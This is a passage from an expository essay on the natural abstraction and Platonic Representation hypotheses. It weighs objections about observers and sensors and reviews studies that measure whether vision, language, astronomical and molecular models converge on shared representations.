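The third pressure, towards simplicity, is the one that addresses encryption. Many different internal arrangements can fit the same data, but neural networks tend to find simple ones, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. Wentworth hopes robustness will have a similar effect. He expects training to favour solutions that still work after small changes to the data or the system, and expects those solutions to use natural abstractions.

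Huh and colleagues emphasise growing capacity, while Wentworth and Lorell emphasise limits. The two views can be reconciled, because a model can be large enough to find a good summary and still far too small to store everything it has seen. But a system with practically unlimited memory and computing power could track every detail and would have little need for summaries.

The case for shared abstractions is weaker for animals with small brains and few tasks. The argument from many tasks applies only to systems that have to do many things well, and Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems might not converge. Software that keeps a car in its lane and software that predicts protein structure may have little in common, and each may work best with shortcuts that would be useless elsewhere. A bumblebee has more tasks than either program, but far fewer than a person or a large language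 model. If the three pressures produce shared abstractions, general-purpose AI systems should share more with one another than insects with different senses do.

### Whose summary of the gas?

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that a summary depends on the observer as well as the world. They illustrate this with pressure, Wentworth's own standard example. Pressure groups together all the arrangements of molecules that push equally hard on the walls of a container. Someone who cared about the position of one molecule would instead group the arrangements by where that molecule was. Knowing the pressure wouldn't help, since the molecule could be anywhere at any pressure.

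Wentworth replies that an observer cannot get another grouping just by wanting one. Predicting where the molecule will be much later would require knowing the present state of the gas with extraordinary precision, because small errors grow quickly. In the AXRP interview he gives the example of billiard balls, where each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about where a ball is heading. At that rate, an error of a nanometre would exceed a metre after 30 collisions. Whatever observers care about, those with ordinary instruments can predict little about the gas's distant future beyond its temperature, pressure and volume.

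This answers the objection about what the observer wants, but Wentworth accepts that an observer with different receptors may still end up with a different summary. An observer's instruments determine which states of the gas look different, and so which information there is to summarise.

How much Wentworth concedes depends on how the sensors differ. Greater precision helps little in a system like the billiard table. If errors double with every collision, an instrument a thousand times more precise extends a prediction by only about ten collisions. Access to a different kind of signal can matter far more. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Observers in the two beams would learn entirely different things about the house, and Wentworth agreed that each abstraction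 would belong to its own region of space. Ultraviolet vision and the electric sense likewise give animals access to a different kind of signal.

### The two cameras

Another objection starts with two systems that explore the same world with the same goals, using cameras that are identical except that one records colour and the other only black and white. The first system develops an abstraction for blue and the second doesn't. This case alone is not a counterexample, for the same reason that the islanders who have never seen snow are not one. But for any abstraction, someone could design a sensor that prevents a system from forming it, and could do much the same by changing the system's goals. If defenders of the hypothesis blame the sensor every time, they are left claiming only that similar systems in similar surroundings form similar abstractions, which few people would dispute.

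The hypothesis is nontrivial because it limits how observers' abstractions can differ. Wentworth holds that the world contains a discrete set of natural abstractions, from which different observers select different ones. He therefore denies that two minds could have notions of snow that differ only slightly.

Animal experiments could test whether other concepts also lack near misses, but the results so far don't fit this prediction well. For example, the pigeons that judged sets of icons by how varied they were agree with people about sets of sixteen icons but not about sets of two. Variety and sameness each have a precise definition, so they could both count as available abstractions, but the prediction would rule out very little if every near miss could be counted this way. Testing the prediction requires a way to specify in advance which abstractions are available, and natural latents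 provide one only when somebody can specify the observations and check both conditions.

### Instruments and missing senses

Another reply to the camera argument is that a sufficiently general agent need not be limited to the senses it started with. People cannot see infrared light, but they discovered it and built thermal cameras. Wentworth argues that this kind of generality is useful for some goals, because an agent may not find out until late what it will need. For example, a player who learns how to win a game only near the end is better off first gathering information and resources that would be useful under almost any rules. Such an agent would learn many abstractions early and others when it needed them.

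New instruments can also change which grouping is most useful. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth discusses whether a whale is a fish. For someone interested in body shape, it is still more useful to group whales with fish than with mammals. Once biologists could read genetic code, descent became the better guide to most of what they wanted to know, including metabolism, and by descent whales are clearly mammals. Two observers with different instruments might therefore disagree about how to classify whales, then agree once they both use a DNA sequencer.

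This reply is convincing for agents that can form theories, build instruments and notice that something is missing. Humans are the only animals known to do this with any generality. The reply gives no reason to expect a bee to acquire the concept of red, or an elephantnose fish the concept of ultraviolet. An AI system that can run experiments and use tools is closer to the human case, whereas an image model with a fixed training set is closer to the bee. Even a capable agent can discover a property only if it leaves a trace in something the agent can sense or build. People could discover infrared light, for example, because it warms things and they could measure the warmth.

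The other main reply is that deaf-blind people master most common concepts without sight or hearing. Some have learned to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and feeling the lips and throat move, a method called Tadoma. So for many abstractions, touch can carry enough information to replace sight and hearing. This is much stronger evidence than an animal's choice between a cube and a sphere, because it covers thousands of concepts, many of them only distantly related to anything one can touch.

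A deaf-blind person who learns a language has a human brain, which evolved in ancestors who could see and hear, and the language's speakers have already chosen which concepts to name. Learning the language this way shows that someone can acquire these concepts through touch with help from people who have them. A bat, or a model trained only on sonar, would have to find them without a teacher.

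## What vision and language models have been found to share

Most tests of convergence across modalities compare image models with language models, using photographs and their captions. An image model turns each photograph into a vector, a language model trained only on text does the same with the caption, and researchers check whether both models place the same items close together. People who can see wrote most text, so agreement between these models is weaker evidence about different senses than agreement between a model trained on camera images and one trained on sonar data would be.

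### Counting shared neighbours

The usual measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, one lists the *k* items closest to it according to the first model and the *k* closest according to the second, and works out what fraction of the entries the two lists share. The score for a pair of models is the average over all *n* items:

score = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*₁(*i*) ∩ *N*₂(*i*)| / *k*,

where *N*₁(*i*) and *N*₂(*i*) are the two lists for item *i*. A score of 1 means that every pair of lists has the same members.

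Suppose that two models process five photographs and their captions, and that *k* is 2. In this invented case, each list gives the nearest item first:

| Item | Nearest by photograph | Nearest by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | bridge, ferry | ferry, bridge | 2 |
| Bridge | canal, ferry | road, ferry | 1 |
| Ferry | bridge, canal | canal, bridge | 2 |
| Barn | ferry, road | road, bridge | 1 |
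| Road | barn, ferry | bridge, barn | 1 |

The lists share seven of ten possible entries, so the score is 0.7. Random lists would score 0.5 on average, because each list contains two of an item's four possible neighbours. In general, the average score for random lists is *k*/(*n* − 1). If *k* is 1, only the first entry in each list counts, and the score is 0 because none of the first entries match. Two models can therefore give items fairly similar neighbourhoods but a different nearest neighbour in every case.

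### A rising trend and a low score

Huh and colleagues set *k* to 10 and used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image models also matched language models more closely. The CLIP image models, which learn from captions, matched language models most closely, but less so after further training to classify photographs. Language models that matched an image model more closely also did better on common-sense questions and mathematical problems.

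In a separate comparison of 78 image models, those that could solve many kinds of visual task had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. One would expect this if having to solve many tasks narrows the choice of representation.

Huh and colleagues also reproduced an earlier finding that language models arrange colour words much as people arrange the colours themselves. They got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in photographs. A text-only model can therefore learn something about colour even though text does not directly convey it, but it learns this from the writing of people who could see colours.

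The highest score between a language model and an image model was only 0.16, which means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours matched. This is still far above chance, since random lists would score about 0.01 with 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score reflected strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with large differences still to explain.

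### Agreement that appears by chance

Some measures of similarity give high scores even to models that have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced this to the models' width (the number of entries in their vectors) and depth (the number of layers).

Width matters most for measures that compare all the similarities at once. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which centres each model's table of similarities, compares the two, and gives 1 if they are proportional. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly all at right angles to one another. Two unrelated wide models can therefore both represent every item as about equally different from every other, and their tables match for that reason alone. This spurious score grows roughly with the ratio of width to the number of items, which was as high as 8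 in the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated.

The depth of two models can affect how similar they appear, because nobody knows in advance which of their layers to compare. Researchers usually try every pair of layers and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each photograph had the wrong one, searched all the layers again and recorded the best score. They repeated this 200 times and took a threshold *τ* that about 95 per cent of the shuffled scores did not exceed. The corrected score is

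*s*′ = (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*),

or zero if the original score *s* is below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.40 falls to 0.14 if the threshold is 0.30, while perfect agreement still scores 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models, using the same 1,024 pictures. CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and at 0.45 afterwards. For another global measure, which rotates one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85, because chance has little effect on that measure when *k* is much smaller than *n*. Video models gave similar results, although the smaller ones matched language models poorly regardless of the language models' ability.

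Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours. This claim is weaker because models with identical similarity spaces must also have identical neighbours, but models can share neighbours and still differ in how similar they represent items to be. After the correction, the researchers found no agreement about distances, even between close neighbours.

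The correction removed most of the increase in global agreement seen in more capable models, but this does not show that global agreement is absent. The original captions were also very short. When other researchers used longer captions for the same pictures, corrected CKA scores between image and language models rose from 0.66 to 0.82.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Those longer captions come from *Back into Plato's Cave*, in which A. Sophia Koepke and colleagues examined how the results depend on the number of pictures. In a collection of 1,024, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. In the language model they used, the average similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour was 0.50, where 1 means that their vectors point in the same direction. With a million captions, it rose to 0.76. An item in a small collection may therefore have the same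 nearest neighbour in two models because the collection contains no closer match.

Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 test items and searched for their neighbours in increasingly large collections. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours found by the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. This can happen even when both models choose reasonable neighbours. In one example, the image model finds another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in a different pose.

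With up to a million items to choose from, two language models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour between 59 and 62 per cent of the time, and two image models between 35 and 45 per cent. The number of items alone therefore does not seem to explain the fall in agreement between vision and language models. That fall persisted with larger models, other model families, and a new search for the best layers at each size. Detailed captions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not prevent the fall.

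Relative to chance, the overlap grows. Random lists of ten from 15 million items would score less than one in a million on average, so 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance, compared with 14 times for the original score. But most of the surviving matches that the researchers inspected were near-duplicates, such as the same photograph with a slightly different crop, so the increase is less impressive than it sounds.

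If the neighbourhood grows with the collection, however, so that *k* is always 1 per cent of the items, agreement between image and language models stays roughly constant. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, which is also about 1 per cent, so it measured agreement on broad neighbourhoods. The equivalent neighbourhood in a collection of a million items contains 10,000.

This also explains most of the apparent conflict with Gröger and colleagues. The neighbourhoods they call local are the same 1 per cent neighbourhoods, which are coarse compared with those a larger collection can test. They found that agreement on neighbours survives the correction at this scale, which is compatible with it nearly disappearing among the ten closest of 15 million items.

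Koepke and colleagues found much the same pattern for sound and video, in collections of 100,000 items. Agreement between a language model and an audio or video model fell as the collection grew when *k* was fixed, but stayed stable when *k* was 1 per cent of the collection. Better language models matched the video model slightly more closely, but they matched the audio model no better than weaker ones did. The audio captions were brief, which may have limited how closely any language model could match the audio model.

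The researchers also tested pictures with several valid captions and captions that fit several pictures. When they added about ten captions per picture, or pictures per caption, neighbour overlap at *k* = 10 fell by about 90%, while measures based on all the similarities hardly changed. The extra items had mostly filled one model's neighbour lists with versions of the same thing, so the fall reveals a weakness of the measure rather than a disagreement between the models.

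### Whether better language models keep getting closer

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that alignment will keep increasing as models improve. With a million pictures and *k* fixed at 10, the tendency for alignment to rise with model ability largely vanished, though it returned when *k* was 1 per cent of the pictures. Koepke and colleagues also used the original 1,024 pictures to test whether newer models continued the trend. They fitted a line to the 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used and checked how well it predicted the alignment of 36 more recent ones.

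They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the new models' average every time, and negative for worse ones. *R*² was 0.49 when they measured ability by text prediction and 0.30 when they used a common-sense test, so the trend partly continued. When they used tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, it ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. Models that did better on these tests than the strongest of the original 19 did not match the image model any more closely.

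Even this partial success disappeared when Koepke and colleagues changed the analysis. The line failed on every test when they separated recent models trained only to predict text from those with further training, and when they replaced neighbour overlap with global measures. However, they compared all these language models with a single family of image models, DINOv2. If those image models caused the plateau, better ones might allow the trend to resume. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the researchers did not improve the language and image models together.

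### Where the disagreement lies

To find out what the two modalities share, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They had a multimodal model describe each photograph at several lengths, then compared how vision and language models ranked pairs by similarity. As a ceiling, they used the agreement between two image models that process the same photographs. Over all pairs of photographs, this agreement was about 0.95 within a family of models and 0.82 across two families.

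Longer descriptions brought the language models closer to the image models, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Agreement between two language models was high at every length, so the texts contained detail that language models represented consistently. Short descriptions therefore explain only part of the gap. The rest seems to arise because the two kinds of model arrange similar information differently, or because even long descriptions leave out visual detail.

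Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities agree on the coarse layout and organise fine structure differently, with the gap largest where the structure is finest. Their own figures only partly support this:

| What the comparison ranks | Agreement between modalities, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Averages of whole classes | about 84 per cent (0.79 against 0.94) |
| Photographs within one class | 77–85 per cent |
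| All pairs of photographs | 51–58 per cent |

The second row is about as high as the first. It would be the lowest if the order within a class were the main source of disagreement. The lowest figure is for all pairs of photographs. With 1,000 classes of equal size, fewer than one in a thousand of those pairs comes from a single class, so the figure depends almost entirely on how individual photographs compare across classes.

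For example, a photograph of a terrier on a sofa might be closer to one of a cat on a sofa or to one of a spaniel in a field. Averaging each class removes most of the effect of the setting, which may be why agreement on the averages is so much higher. The disagreement would then be about details of individual pictures, as Koepke and colleagues say, but more about how much those details matter relative to the class than about the order of pictures within it. The percentages have different ceilings, though, so one cannot rank them precisely. If two image models agree less about the order within a class, the ceiling there is lower and easier to approach.

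Another analysis supports the first half of their conclusion. The researchers reduced each model's vectors to the few directions along which the items vary most. With three directions, agreement between image and language models reached 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they restored the remaining directions, while agreement between two image models or two language models barely fell. CKA reaches 83 to 92 per cent of its ceiling on the same data because it gives most of its weight to the directions with the most variation.

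### Neighbours and distances

Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways at once. It is local rather than global, and it does not use exact distances, whereas CKA depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences with a global measure that does not use exact distances.

Another way to compare two models is to link all the items in each model's space into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length that connects everything, and count the links the two trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models and 1,024 pictures, agreement on the trees was above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size, as agreement on neighbours did. Across the pairs, tree agreement and neighbour agreement correlated at 0.968.

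You et al. conclude that agreement about which items are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But the tree is not a very independent test of this. When no two distances are equal, the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. Some of the close correlation must come from this overlap.

Their second test required distances to agree as well. If a link appears in both models with lengths *d*₁ and *d*₂, after adjusting for the overall scale of each space, it counts as

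*w* = exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / *t*),

where a smaller *t* makes the test stricter. Two lengths that differ by 10 per cent give a weight of 0.91 when *t* is 1, 0.39 when *t* is 0.1, and almost zero when *t* is 0.01. At those settings, the neighbour scores retained 86, 39 and 6 per cent of their original value, and the tree scores 83, 35 and 5.5 per cent.

Stricter settings will always lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. They put more weight on how the advantage of larger models shrank as the test became stricter. The same happened with videos and their descriptions.

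The drop in scores at the first two settings is about what a typical difference of 10 to 20 per cent in the lengths would produce. Even a 10 per cent difference can change which item is closest, because distances in spaces with thousands of dimensions often vary little from one pair to another. This would help explain why two models can have similar broad neighbourhoods but different closest items once a collection is dense.

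### The same content with different weights

Some experiments test whether one model's vectors can be calculated from the other's, which is a looser test than checking whether items have the same neighbours in both models. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's and measured how well it predicted items not used in the fitting. Such a map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it corrects for differences in weighting, as rescaling did in the petal example.

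Predictions were poor in the early layers of the image models and best in the middle to late layers of both the image and language models. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees had little effect. Removing the background made predictions worse, and removing the objects instead made them worse still. Scrambling the words of a caption also made predictions worse, but only when He and colleagues predicted the language model's vectors from the image model's. The shared information therefore concerns what is in a scene and how its parts relate, more than how the scene looks.

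He and colleagues argue that vision and language models share fine distinctions. They used pairs of generated images from which people had chosen the one that better matched a text prompt. For every pair of models, the preferred images were easier to relate to the prompt than the rejected ones. But this result is an average over 1,000 prompts, and some rejected images may have lacked an object the prompt mentioned, which would be a coarse difference.

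Predictions also improved as the researchers averaged the vectors of more captions for one picture, up to about ten, or more pictures for one caption, up to about seven. Averaging did not help when they shuffled the pairs. Each caption or picture probably adds details of its own, and the average keeps what they have in common. Averaging the photographs in an ImageNet class may raise agreement for the same reason.

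People show a related effect. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), Simkova, Doerig and colleagues asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together, and to do the same with captions in another session. The average arrangement of the photographs correlated at 0.78 with the average arrangement of the captions. The correlation between individual people's arrangements was only 0.16. Some of that difference must come from mistakes and personal habits, which averaging cancels out. A low score between two individual systems can therefore hide structure that becomes clear when many are averaged.

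How well image and language models match also depends on the picture. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, ranked the Wikipedia pictures by how closely four image models agreed about each one. Image and language models matched up to twice as well on the pictures with the most agreement as on those with the least. Two of the four image models had learned from captions, which may have favoured pictures that are easy to describe, but the effect also appeared for the two that had not. A single score for how well image and language models match therefore depends partly on which pictures the researchers chose.

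### Moving a word from one model to another

If two models share an arrangement of concepts, a concept taken from one should be usable in the other. Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* using the Jacobian lens. This method estimates how a small change to a model's vectors at one layer affects its output, averaged over many inputs. For each word, it gives the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word.

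A language model and a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures) each have such directions, but in different coordinates. Murphy and Brostow looked for a single rotation from one set to the other, fitting it on 1,446 words and testing it on others. A rotation can work only if the two models already arrange the words in a similar shape.

In one test, researchers subtracted the direction for "dog" from the direction for "elephant" in Llama 3.1, a language model trained only on text. They rotated the result and added it to the representation of a dog photograph in Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. When asked what was in the picture, Qwen3-VL output "elephant". Across four language models and 24 pairs of objects, the answer changed to the new object 87 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered only one half of a picture with a dog on each side, Qwen3-VL named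 the new object in that half 92 per cent of the time. A rotation fitted on mismatched words never worked.

Some of this effect comes from making the new object's name more likely whatever the picture shows, since the name also appeared in 26 per cent of answers about plain grey images. Directions from GloVe, an older method that uses only how often words occur together in text, changed 51 per cent of answers, so word statistics also explain some of the effect.

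Qwen3-VL had also learned from images paired with text, which could have given it the same arrangement as a language model. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. In all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, a rotated direction from the language model raised the classifier's score for the intended class. On average, the odds of that class rose about twentyfold, but on a logarithmic scale this was only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own direction. Directions from the classifiers also worked in the language models, with a corresponding figure of 20 per cent.

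Most of the transferred effect was also coarse, since closely related classes shared two-thirds of the rise. With that shared part subtracted, the intended class ranked first among its relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance.

### How both sets of results can hold

The rotation requires much less agreement between models than a nearest-neighbour search does. The arrangement of word directions in the language models correlated at only 0.33 with the arrangement in the visual part of Qwen3-VL, yet this was enough to change most of the answers. An added vector only has to make "elephant" more likely than the other likely words, whereas in a collection of 15 million pictures, a tiny difference in distance can give two models different nearest neighbours.

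The two kinds of test also compare different things. Object names stand for whole categories, and a set of a thousand or so is sparse, like the original 1,024 pictures. Image and language models also matched well on the averages of the ImageNet classes. Models can arrange categories similarly and still differ in which two photographs, out of millions, they place closest together.

People supplied many of those categories. The classifiers had never processed text, but they had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes that people chose and named. Murphy and Brostow also tested DINO models, which learn from photographs without labels, by adding a simple classifier after training. The resulting directions matched those of language models less closely than directions from a network with random layers did. Yet the ordinary representations of DINO models align with those of language models,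 as in the DINOv2 results above. A model can acquire some of the shared similarity structure without labels, but the match between word directions seems to depend on training the whole model to name things.

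## Models trained on other sensors and instruments

Human sight shaped the captions and class names in those tests, so two models that learn from different instruments, without any human descriptions, would be a closer parallel to the bat and the bee. Philosophers were already debating a simple version of this case in the 1990s.

### Colour networks with different inputs

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's meaning lies in its position in a network's space of internal states, so that concepts close together are similar in meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this works only within a single space. Two networks may have different numbers of units and different connections, so comparing positions across them requires first knowing which dimensions mean the same thing, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

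In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied that the dimensions need not match, because one can compare distances instead. Neuroscientists introduced much the same method ten years later, calling it representational similarity analysis.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to label 627 colour samples red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Their data were measurements of the light from each sample at different wavelengths. They gave different networks the data in different formats, which they likened to the senses of different species. One format had 12 decimal numbers for each sample, and another had the same numbers as 96 binary digits. A third spread each number over five units, each of which responded most strongly to a different value. The fourth had only the three digits of the sample's place in the list, with no measurements. The list ran in colour order,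 starting with 115 reds and 120 yellows, so a sample's place was a clue to its colour.

Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each format and compared their hidden units, which lie between input and output. Networks with the same format correlated above 0.87. Networks with different formats correlated above 0.8 if both formats contained the light measurements, and somewhat lower if one format used list positions. In a second experiment, networks trained on light and networks trained on list positions correlated at only about 0.3, which the researchers attributed mainly to shorter training. The number of hidden units made little difference. Networks with three to ten hidden units and the same format correlated at 0.93 on average.

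Churchland called this work a "decisive answer" to the challenge. But all the networks had learned the same five labels, which could produce much of the agreement. Suppose that each network puts all samples with the same label at one point, and that the distances between the five points vary independently from network to network, with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of their average. If the groups are equal in size, about a fifth of the pairs share a label. Two such networks would then have a correlation of about

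0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3²) = 0.69,

even though they agree on nothing except the labels.

The correlation of 0.3 shows that shared labels do not guarantee even that much agreement. The three formats based on light were also similar before any training. Two of them correlated at nearly 1, and the third correlated with both at about 0.6, so they were more like three records of what one eye sees than like three senses. Agreement was weakest for the list positions, the only input of a different kind.

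Fodor and Lepore (1999) were not persuaded either, for a different reason. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, they point out that the dimensions of a neural space are neurons, whereas the dimensions of a space of meanings are properties such as hardness or weight, so two networks could have similar states that mean different things. They imagine one person whose concept of a rock involves only hardness, colour and weight, and another who agrees about all three but also believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. The two concepts match on every shared dimension but hardly seem to be the same.

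Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that a similar problem, mistaken inferences about mechanism, could explain contradictory findings about whether artificial networks see as primates do. For example, if the sweetest fruits in a test were always the reddest, a system that responded to sugar and one that responded to colour could produce the same distances between fruits.

Researchers therefore cannot establish what two systems' states represent from distances alone. They can learn more if they also have independent measurements of the things the states might represent, as astronomers do for galaxies.

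### Reading galaxies through two telescopes

*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models on galaxies that several instruments had observed. Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on a telescope in Hawaii, took pictures in mostly visible light, and the James Webb Space Telescope took infrared pictures. A third instrument, DESI, recorded spectra, which give the brightness of a galaxy's light at each wavelength but no picture.

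Nine of the families were general-purpose models trained on ordinary photographs, videos or pictures with text. The other two were trained on astronomical data, AstroPT on pictures of galaxies and Specformer on DESI spectra alone. The researchers did not train any of the models further. Some of the general-purpose models may have had galaxy pictures from the internet in their training data, but several were trained on a photograph collection with no galaxy category.

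The researchers tried to predict three physical quantities from each model's representation of a galaxy image. Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, which indicates its distance. Stellar mass is the total mass of the galaxy's stars, and the specific star formation rate is how fast the galaxy forms new stars relative to that mass. For each quantity, they fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation on some galaxies and tested it on others, using 45,000 galaxies in total.

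Larger models generally did better. The largest version of V-JEPA 2, a general-purpose model trained mainly on video, had the highest average scores with both telescopes, slightly above the largest AstroPT. Its *R*² values were:

| Quantity | Visible-light pictures | Infrared pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Redshift | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Stellar mass | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Star formation rate | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The differences fit what each telescope detects. Much of a galaxy's infrared light comes from small, long-lived stars, and dust blocks little of it, so infrared pictures are a good guide to the galaxy's mass. Young stars show up better in visible and ultraviolet light. Both columns used the same model, so the telescope determined how much the model could recover, as the receptors did in the petal example.

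Models that recovered a quantity well from one telescope's pictures also tended to recover it well from the other's. The models also organised the quantities in similar ways. In all of them, for instance, the direction for greater mass pointed partly the same way as the direction for greater redshift. This overlap reflects the limits of telescopes more than the nature of galaxies. Distant galaxies look faint, so astronomers are more likely to detect the massive ones, which makes the distant galaxies in their catalogues unusually massive. Systems with different sensors can therefore share a regularity because their sensors miss the same objects.

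### Matching pictures to spectra

When Borrell and colleagues compared visible-light with infrared pictures, they used the same model for both, which resembles one animal using two senses. Their comparison of pictures with spectra is more like comparing two species, because Specformer had never processed a picture and the image models had never processed a spectrum.

Each of 18,600 galaxies had two lists of its ten nearest neighbours, one based on pictures and one on spectra. After a correction for chance, the two lists overlapped by 0.5 to 1.4 per cent, depending on the image model. That is about one shared neighbour for every 7 to 20 galaxies, whereas random lists would share one for every 186. AstroPT, which was trained on galaxies, had the highest overlap, so that training may have helped here.

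Different sensors only partly explain such a low score. The researchers also compared Hyper Suprime-Cam's pictures with those of a similar ground-based survey, using the same model for both, and the overlap was still only 0.6 to 3.8 per cent. Crowding among that sample's 102,000 galaxies would by itself lower the overlap.

Within most families, the versions that encoded more physics also matched the spectra better. In ViT, a family of photograph classifiers, the average *R*² for visible-light pictures rose from 0.42 in the smallest version to 0.48 in the largest, and the overlap with spectra rose from 1.02 to 1.14 per cent. But this relationship doesn't hold across families. The largest V-JEPA 2 had a higher average *R*² than the largest ViT, at 0.51, but a lower overlap than even the smallest ViT, at 0.89 per cent.

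Borrell and colleagues also excluded the DINOv3 family from this analysis because it behaved differently. Its smaller models had been trained to imitate its largest one. The larger these smaller models were, the more they resembled the largest one and the less they resembled models from other families.

The researchers argue that shared physical content must explain the match between pictures and spectra, because the two have almost nothing in common as data. Colour may be a simpler explanation. Each picture combined three colour bands, which amount to a very coarse spectrum, so sorting galaxies from blue to red could produce some of the match. Colour does carry information about a galaxy's stars and its redshift, but a match based on colour would show only that both models encode an obvious property of the light. It would not show that both encode the mass of the stars.

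Agreement about the overall arrangement of galaxies followed a different pattern. CKA scores between pictures and spectra ranged from 0.16 to 0.46, showing some agreement, but the evidence that it rose with physics performance was only borderline. Comparisons between pictures showed no clear rise. Borrell and colleagues take this pattern as support for Gröger and colleagues' "Aristotelian" hypothesis.

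The study does not establish why only neighbour agreement tracked performance. One possible reason is that CKA gives more weight to the directions in which representations vary most. In pictures of galaxies, those might be apparent size and brightness, which even a weak model can represent. A better model could then give many galaxies different nearest neighbours while hardly changing the overall layout.

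Another experiment suggests that global agreement also depends partly on the physical quantities, even though it does not rise with how well a model encodes them. In 21 pairs of image models, the researchers removed the directions that encoded the three quantities. CKA fell by an average of 21 per cent and neighbour overlap by 7 per cent. When they removed the same number of random directions instead, CKA stayed the same and neighbour overlap rose by 7 per cent.

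This experiment partly answers Fodor and Lepore's objection, because it links the agreement between two models to particular properties of galaxies. However, both models in each pair had learned from photographs and were processing pictures from the same telescope. The researchers did not repeat the test with Specformer or read the three quantities out of it, so there is less direct evidence that pictures and spectra lead to the same physical abstractions.

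### Different descriptions of the same matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. These models learn from descriptions of matter, not from sensor readings. Some learned from text strings that specify a molecule's atoms and bonds, such as CCO for ethanol, and others from the position of each atom in space. The protein models used either the sequence of a protein's building blocks or its folded structure.

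Models that used strings agreed with models that used atomic positions about small molecules more than the best pairs of language and image models agree about pictures. For proteins, agreement between sequence and structure models was nearly twice as strong as it was for small molecules. The small-molecule models agreed because the strings left out little that mattered. Nearly all the molecules were close to their most stable shape, which depends mostly on which atoms are bonded to which. If the same molecules had been bent into many different shapes, the positions of their atoms would have changed while their strings stayed the same.

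On materials like those in their training data, models that predicted energy more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate model. Less accurate models differed from the best one and from one another, as the weaker image models did in Huh and colleagues' comparison.

Among the models tested on small molecules, MACE-OFF was an exception because it predicted energies accurately but its representation had little in common with those of the other accurate models. It had learned from small molecules, while most of the others had learned from materials, and Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that its representation works less well on other data. Orb V3 did much better than MACE-OFF on a more varied set of molecules. A narrow task can have more than one good solution, which fits Huh and colleagues' argument that convergence depends on models having to do many tasks.

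The researchers then gave models trained mostly on materials a set of larger, more complex molecules unlike anything in their training. Nearly all the models did badly, but they became more alike in what they represented. To measure this, Edamadaka and colleagues took each item's nearest neighbour in model A and found its rank among the item's neighbours in model B. For *N* items, the information imbalance is approximately

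Δ(A → B) = (2/*N*) × the average rank in B.

With 1,000 items, an average rank of 5 gives 0.01, meaning that A's neighbours predict B's very well, and an average rank of 500 gives 1, meaning that they don't predict them at all. For the unfamiliar molecules, the values were low in both directions for most pairs of models, so the models contained nearly the same information. They had all lost the details needed to predict energy.

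Two models can have similar representations because neither represents much, so similarity alone is weak evidence that they have captured what is there. The networks' designs seem to have caused some of this similarity, since the models that most resembled each other on the unfamiliar molecules had similar designs. On familiar materials, the models that most resembled each other had similar training data.

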